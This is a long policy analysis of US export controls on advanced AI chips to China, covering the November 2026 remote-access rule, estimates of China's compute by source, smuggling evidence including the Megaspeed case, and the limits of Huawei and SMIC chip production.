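A Chinese company could rent chips instead of buying them. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent all of them to a Chinese developer, which could train the same model on them as it would have in China.

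The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect when it was published on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a BIS rule. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", in line with an executive order.

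The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. A centre that starts providing such access after receiving its chips also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

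Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS prevents some obvious evasions. Data centres count as one if their operators network them to share resources and balance work. American chips aren't exempt when they are inside a foreign-made server, even though export rules often ignore small amounts of American content.

Centres that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company planning to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal.

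A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS judged that chips sent there were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. American officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

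The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. It keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so BIS can still regulate chips made abroad, and it restores the older licence requirements for several groups of countries. American policy has tightened in some areas, but in July 2026 BIS eased the terms for one large buyer, the United Arab Emirates (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

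### What 12 million units amounts to

Dividing the threshold by the H100's score gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

A foreign data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100s before the new requirement applies, or about 330 B200s, since each B200 scores more than twice as high. The H100s would draw a little under one megawatt, not counting cooling, at the power use Sastry and colleagues give for large clusters. BIS set the limit in units of performance, so the permitted number of chips will keep falling as chips improve.

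What can a developer do with 760 H100s? Suppose it trains a model for 90 days and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed at 16 bits, a reasonable rate for a well-run cluster. Each chip can do about 990 trillion operations per second, so the run comes to

758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about 2% of the 10^26-operation threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The same chips could run perhaps 20 copies of a leading model if each copy needed a few dozen chips. Under the limit, a developer could do research and run a modest service, but training a frontier model would take years.

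TPP measures speed, though, and the rule sets no limit on how long a customer may rent computing power. TPP also doesn't account for memory, so a chip like the H20 can have a low score and still be very useful for inference.

### The gaps that remain

The clearest gap is inside the United States. Export controls apply when goods leave the country or change hands abroad, so they don't cover the use of chips in American data centres. Chinese companies can rent chips from American cloud providers or build data centres in the United States through subsidiaries. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that this route supplies about 13% of China's remote access to American chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The group expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000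 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, rather than Chinese AI development.

Chinese companies may make little use of this route because they distrust it. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that they probably prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. If the US government is worried about what Chinese developers are doing, it might even want them to rent in the United States, where it can monitor them and cut off their access. But it gains that advantage only if it does monitor them, and the developers still get the computing power. A bill before Congress would bring this kind of access under export control law.

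The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and social media feeds, is harder to police because the chips that rank videos can also train language models. BIS reasons that recommender systems pose less of a threat. But a company that runs a very large video service and also develops leading AI models has a legitimate reason to rent many of these chips.

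Chinese companies can also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each one. Ten such sites could supply about 7,600 H100s. This would work fairly well for serving users, since each site can run its own copies of a model. It would be much less useful for a large training run, because the customer would have to connect the sites, which might then count as a single data centre.

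Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that the new licence requirement would probably push smuggling networks from South-East Asia towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe. The requirement applies to five countries and doesn't cover those places. The Diffusion Rule would have covered them by requiring licences worldwide, but it was repealed.

Ownership is another weak point, mostly for goods other than AI chips. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the change from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension matters less for AI chips, because those rules already apply according to where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. But a Chinese chipmaker that needs a licence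 for equipment or parts only because it is on the Entity List could avoid that requirement by buying through a new subsidiary.

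## How much computing power do Chinese developers have, and where does it come from?

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, according to the most detailed public estimate. Slightly more than half came from chips that they rented abroad, mostly legally, or that smugglers brought into China. These two sources are the hardest for outsiders to measure.

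### A tally by source

The estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip, grouping them by how Chinese companies had obtained them. He gives each of his ranges a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Source | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% range |
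|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate for legal purchases has the narrowest range because the sellers, mainly Nvidia, are public companies that report their sales. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s. A800s and H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China for only about a year, make up a third of the legal total.

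Legal imports grew little in 2026, even though Washington began to allow sales of the H200. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. The Chinese government was partly responsible. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, which would have more than doubled the legal total. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China.

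Two rough checks support this total. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though he admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. A reader of Zakaria's article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, or half as many if they were counting 8-bit operations. Zakaria's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

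The total also doesn't account for differences in what the chips can do. Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models, and outsiders have not established whether Chinese chips match their specifications. Nvidia doesn't repair large clusters of smuggled chips, and Zakaria made no deduction for chips that have burned out.

### The gap with the United States

Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the time of Zakaria's estimate, so Chinese developers had access to roughly 14% of the total. Other published shares are lower because they exclude some sources of computing power. Epoch AI's figure of about 10%, based on customs records and domestic production, excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers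 bought, estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the chips installed in the United States provide about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. It estimates that strict enforcement would widen the gap to twelve times in 2027. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

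These figures go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, Chinese developers would need more than 9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 just to keep their 14% share. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 70% of the Chinese total nine months earlier.

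Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him reasoning that AI is a parallel computing problem, so Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. Pooling chips can work for a single training run, as CSIS's comparison of clusters showed. But China's chips are split among many companies and several countries, and a developer can't easily combine a Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia with rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Developers also need the same chips to serve users.

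### Estimating smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines separate estimates from each end of the smuggling route.

For the supply end, the researchers listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or disappeared, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese end, they used journalists' interviews with dealers to multiply the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle, and got about 700,000.

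Estimates of Chinese developers' computing power depend heavily on how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all chip smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based the central estimate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to the chip trade.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known cases. In one, American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over $2.5 billion worth of servers that allegedly went to a front company. The other concerns 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it checked a customer called Megaspeed. Nvidia has since said it identified substantially all of them. If that is right, the list shrinks by about two-fifths, although Epoch AI's model already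 included the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China.

Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria extended that figure to 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS researchers' approach to count Chinese dealers. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. Zakaria raised his 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after hearing about the Supermicro charges.

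### What trade statistics can show

Trade records are another way to look for smuggling, because two countries should both record a shipment between them. Suppose Taiwan exports $100 million worth of servers to Malaysia and a dealer there sends them on to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it lists the country it shipped the goods to, while China records an import from Taiwan because it lists the country where they were made. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan will then be $100 million higher than Taiwan's recorded server exports to China.

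*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses this method. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The ratio shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, and companies ship many legal goods through third countries.

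Prices are better evidence. The shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. Only servers full of AI chips cost that much, and the average would be higher without the ordinary servers mixed in. The average price rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues conclude that public records show at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. Licensed H200s could explain some of it, but probably not much. The 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate would cost only $1.4 billion at about $34,000 a chip, the average that Megaspeed paid.

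The firm also gives a much larger total, saying its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the power use for large clusters given earlier, that would be about 1.2 million H100s. It would be more in H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. This total is nearly twice Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it includes chips that arrived after Epoch AI's count ended. Public trade records can't confirm it. The $11 billion would buy about 325,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price, so the estimate for most of the 1.5 gigawatts must rest on shipments from earlier years, routes such as re-exports from the United States, or private data that outsiders can't check.

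In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's study of known cases, found a smaller gap between Malaysian and Chinese records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. It can't simply be added to the Taiwanese figures or the known cases, because the same servers could appear in all of them.

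Individual records confirm that restricted chips reach China, but they document far fewer chips than the estimates. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through third countries to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, most of which went to institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly. Its findings are little help in choosing between estimates of 300,000 chips and a million.

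### Chips rented abroad

Renting is harder to measure than smuggling in one respect, because it was mostly legal and so led to few investigations. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say. He added up known projects, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, then allowed for projects he had missed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post meant only to set limits, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

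Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Zakaria's figures put the share at 36%. The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that, without the November 2026 rule, the computing power rented abroad would have grown from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Zakaria's estimate for all Chinese compute at the end of 2025 is also 2.8 million.

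Zakaria thought Chinese companies were already renting about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while IFP did not expect them to reach that level until the end of 2026. Rental grew in the meantime, so either one estimate is wrong or the two count different things. The projected increase of 1.8 million is less certain than the starting point, because it assumes that suppliers will complete the planned data centres and fill them with Chinese customers.

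Zakaria suspects that communication delays prevent Chinese developers from using the rented chips for large training runs. But a developer could train a model at a single large site, since the chips there exchange data with each other, not with China. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of his article suggested.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, shows how easily legal rental and suspected smuggling can overlap. Its ownership matters because the licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

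In November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced that requirement, a newly created Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, Megaspeed had no customers or experience of running data centres at the time, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed heavily and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes renting the chips look little different from owning them.

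Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under the new licences. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and found substantially all the missing chips, but it didn't publish a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

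American officials were slow to act. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials the following month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that June. But McGuire says Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Suppliers could sell to that affiliate without a licence because it was in the United States. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department then delayed Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List for months, despite pressure from the Treasury secretary and others.

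BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in late November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. One of the seven is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026), Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

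Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips to China. He said he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for where Nvidia's customers sold them. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, complains that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and never got a clear answer. He wants investigators to trace the chips to individual data centres through Nvidia and all its customers. Until someone does, a tally like Zakaria's could count the 50,000 chips as either smuggled or rented.

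### First effects of the November 2026 rule

Companies began to change their plans within days of the rule requiring licences for large-scale rental to Chinese customers. On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

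Lenders and suppliers reacted too. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries that now need licences, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already on order, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

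Most of these effects concern future supply. Existing centres have until February 2027 to get licences, so Chinese companies may so far have lost little of the computing power they were already renting. BIS could also approve many of the applications. Tencent and Alibaba had reason to mention the rule to investors even if it ends up having little effect, because it could excuse later delays. The paused loan and the undelivered servers are stronger evidence than those statements because lenders and suppliers are giving up business.

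The losses will probably be uneven. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, told Kok and colleagues that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu could rely on earlier investments in data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from those companies, which are also their rivals.

### Can governments police the chips?

One could conclude from the leaks that chips can't work as a chokepoint because nobody can police them. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies have obtained about as much computing power from smugglers as from legal imports. Seizures are tiny in comparison. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about a thousandth of the trade that SemiAnalysis finds in public records for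 that year.

McGuire instead blames weak enforcement, and calls Nvidia's role a massive compliance failure. The evidence on large-scale smuggling mostly supports him. In the biggest known cases, obscure companies ordered far more chips than they had any clear use for. Grunewald notes that the servers Supermicro allegedly supplied to one Bangkok company would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, when all of Thailand's data centres have a few hundred megawatts between them. A supplier or an official could have noticed this without catching smugglers at a border. Rental is even weaker evidence that enforcement is impossible, because it was mostly legal until November 2026.

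Epoch AI lists one dealer who sold smuggled chips for $103 million that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay twice the price if Chinese chips were a good substitute or if smugglers could meet demand. The premium is therefore evidence that the controls still create a shortage, though it also gives smugglers a strong reason to continue.

But large cases are also the easiest to discover, so the known cases probably make the trade look more concentrated than it is. In 2024, reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers offering restricted chips in China, where selling them is not illegal. Many of these sellers offered small quantities. Better checks on big customers would do little to stop such sellers if the sellers could get chips elsewhere. An order of a few dozen chips won't fill a data centre, but it may be enough for a university laboratory working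 on a military project.

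## Can China make enough advanced chips of its own?

China makes AI chips, but far too few to replace the foreign ones its developers buy, rent and smuggle. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship that year. The Chinese foundry SMIC has to make Huawei's processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and Chinese memory makers have only begun to produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside them.

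### Printing fine patterns with older machines

SMIC prints its chips with DUV light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. The best DUV machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. These immersion machines can print features of roughly 28-nanometre grade with one exposure, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

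Finer chips require multipatterning, in which engineers split a dense layer of circuitry into two or more sparser patterns. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the first pattern and etches it into the surface, then coats the wafer again and prints the next pattern in the gaps. SMIC can make 7-nanometre-grade chips this way, but every extra pass takes more machine time, and an alignment error of a few nanometres can ruin a chip.

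ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China is 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking because it lacks EUV, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). The DUV machines that ASML sells to China use a design from 2015, which has since gone through eight generations of improvements. Fouquet has a commercial interest in the subject, and he also argues that keeping China a reasonable distance behind works better than cutting it off.

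The gap appears smaller in a comparison of finished chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030, because SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20%.

### How many chips on a wafer work

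A speck of dust or a badly printed line can disable a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, it is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Large dies suffer most, and AI chips have very large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those worked, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate.

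Huawei seems to have responded to this problem by making its dies smaller. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the phone example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its actual yields, and designers can often save a flawed die by switching off the damaged part.

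The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the factory capacity Huawei needs. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 two-die chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. Large modern factories process tens of thousands a month, so poor yields alone probably don't explain why Huawei makes so few chips, even though SMIC also needs its advanced lines for phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

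SMIC has also made fewer of Huawei's chips than Huawei's sales suggest. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) estimates that these wafers held more than 2 million dies, enough for about a million 910Cs. These dies may help explain why estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

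### The memory shortage

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory dies thinner than a hair, stacks eight or more of them and connects the layers with thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer can spoil the stack. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, already produces ordinary memory in large quantities but is only beginning to produce HBM.

Chinese companies prepared for the shortage by buying about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

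| Ascend chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six would have Chinese HBM. Even that estimate may be too high, because Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but hasn't named the supplier. The smuggling figures are even less reliable, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

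Prices also suggest that memory is scarce. Chinese manufacturers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months in 2026 as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). But memory prices rose worldwide, so export controls explain only part of the increase.

CXMT is quickly expanding its HBM production. SemiAnalysis estimates that it used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using these figures, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to just under 1 million H100s in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That is only slightly more than it will make in 2026, because it will have used up the stockpile by 2028.

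### Huawei's output and its plans to 2028

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028 | Just under 1 million, with Chinese HBM only | Nearly 100 million |

These are Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia's advantage comes more from the power of each chip than from the number it sells. The Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's 2022 H100, although it moves data to and from memory about as fast. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at the 4-bit operations that developers increasingly use to run models. The gap is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar and offers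 the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 and again with the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's processes can't provide most of that improvement, so Huawei will need larger dies or more of them in each package. The 970 should come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. In September 2026, Huawei moved the planned launch of the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Launching a chip earlier does little to raise total output if memory supply limits production.

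Even with much more HBM, Huawei would produce far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's in computing power, because Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in computing power and about 3% in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some uses.

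Some critics of chip sales to China exaggerate Huawei's weakness. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. A hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's output this year. Huawei is far behind, but a few years of very fast growth would matter.

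Huawei's plan for the 2030s is to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has begun with phone chips and reports a 54% gain in transistor density. AI chips are much harder to stack because both large dies have to work and together they produce hundreds of watts of heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser dies two years earlier.

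### From an EUV prototype to a production line

A Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC avoid most multipatterning. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by copying ASML's machines, using some components from old ones. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

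Even after making a working chip, China would still be far from mass production. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the amount of light limits how fast it can print wafers. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate 15-watt light source, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The first ASML machines used for mass production had about 250 watts, so a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to give a wafer the same dose of light.

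Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with extremely smooth mirrors. Each mirror takes months to make, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to match those of ASML's German supplier, Zeiss. The machine must also run for long periods without contaminating its mirrors or losing alignment, and the manufacturer must be able to build many copies. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each machine has more than 100,000 components. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. ASML expects to deliver about 65 machines in 2026.

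Low and colleagues use ASML's history to set a starting estimate of the late 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese EUV. China might be faster because it knows the technology works and can study ASML's choices. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that success was "just a question of timeline". South Korean specialists are more sceptical. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

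In June 2026, Low and colleagues forecast that China would produce immersion DUV lithography machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, ChinaTechNews relayed a report by The Information that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun mass production of such machines, with deliveries due that year to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. The term "mass production" overstates the output, which *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The leading Chinese machine also uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The forecast could still prove right about commercial scale, but China started production sooner than the forecast might have led readers to expect.

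### Larger clusters and cheap electricity

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. At Epoch AI's ratings of 0.76 H100-equivalents for a 910C and about 2.5 for a Blackwell chip, the Huawei system has about 60% more computing power than the Nvidia rack but uses more than five times as many chips. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that outsiders should therefore judge Huawei by its systems, including their networks and software, rather than by single chips.

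Linking many chips works best for jobs that engineers can divide so that most data travels only a short way. Many current models consist of "experts", sections of the network that each handle only some of the input. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. But Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will link up to 8,192 chips and can't give every pair a full-speed connection. Messages between distant chips have to share links and may be delayed. Using more chips and cables also leads to more breakdowns.

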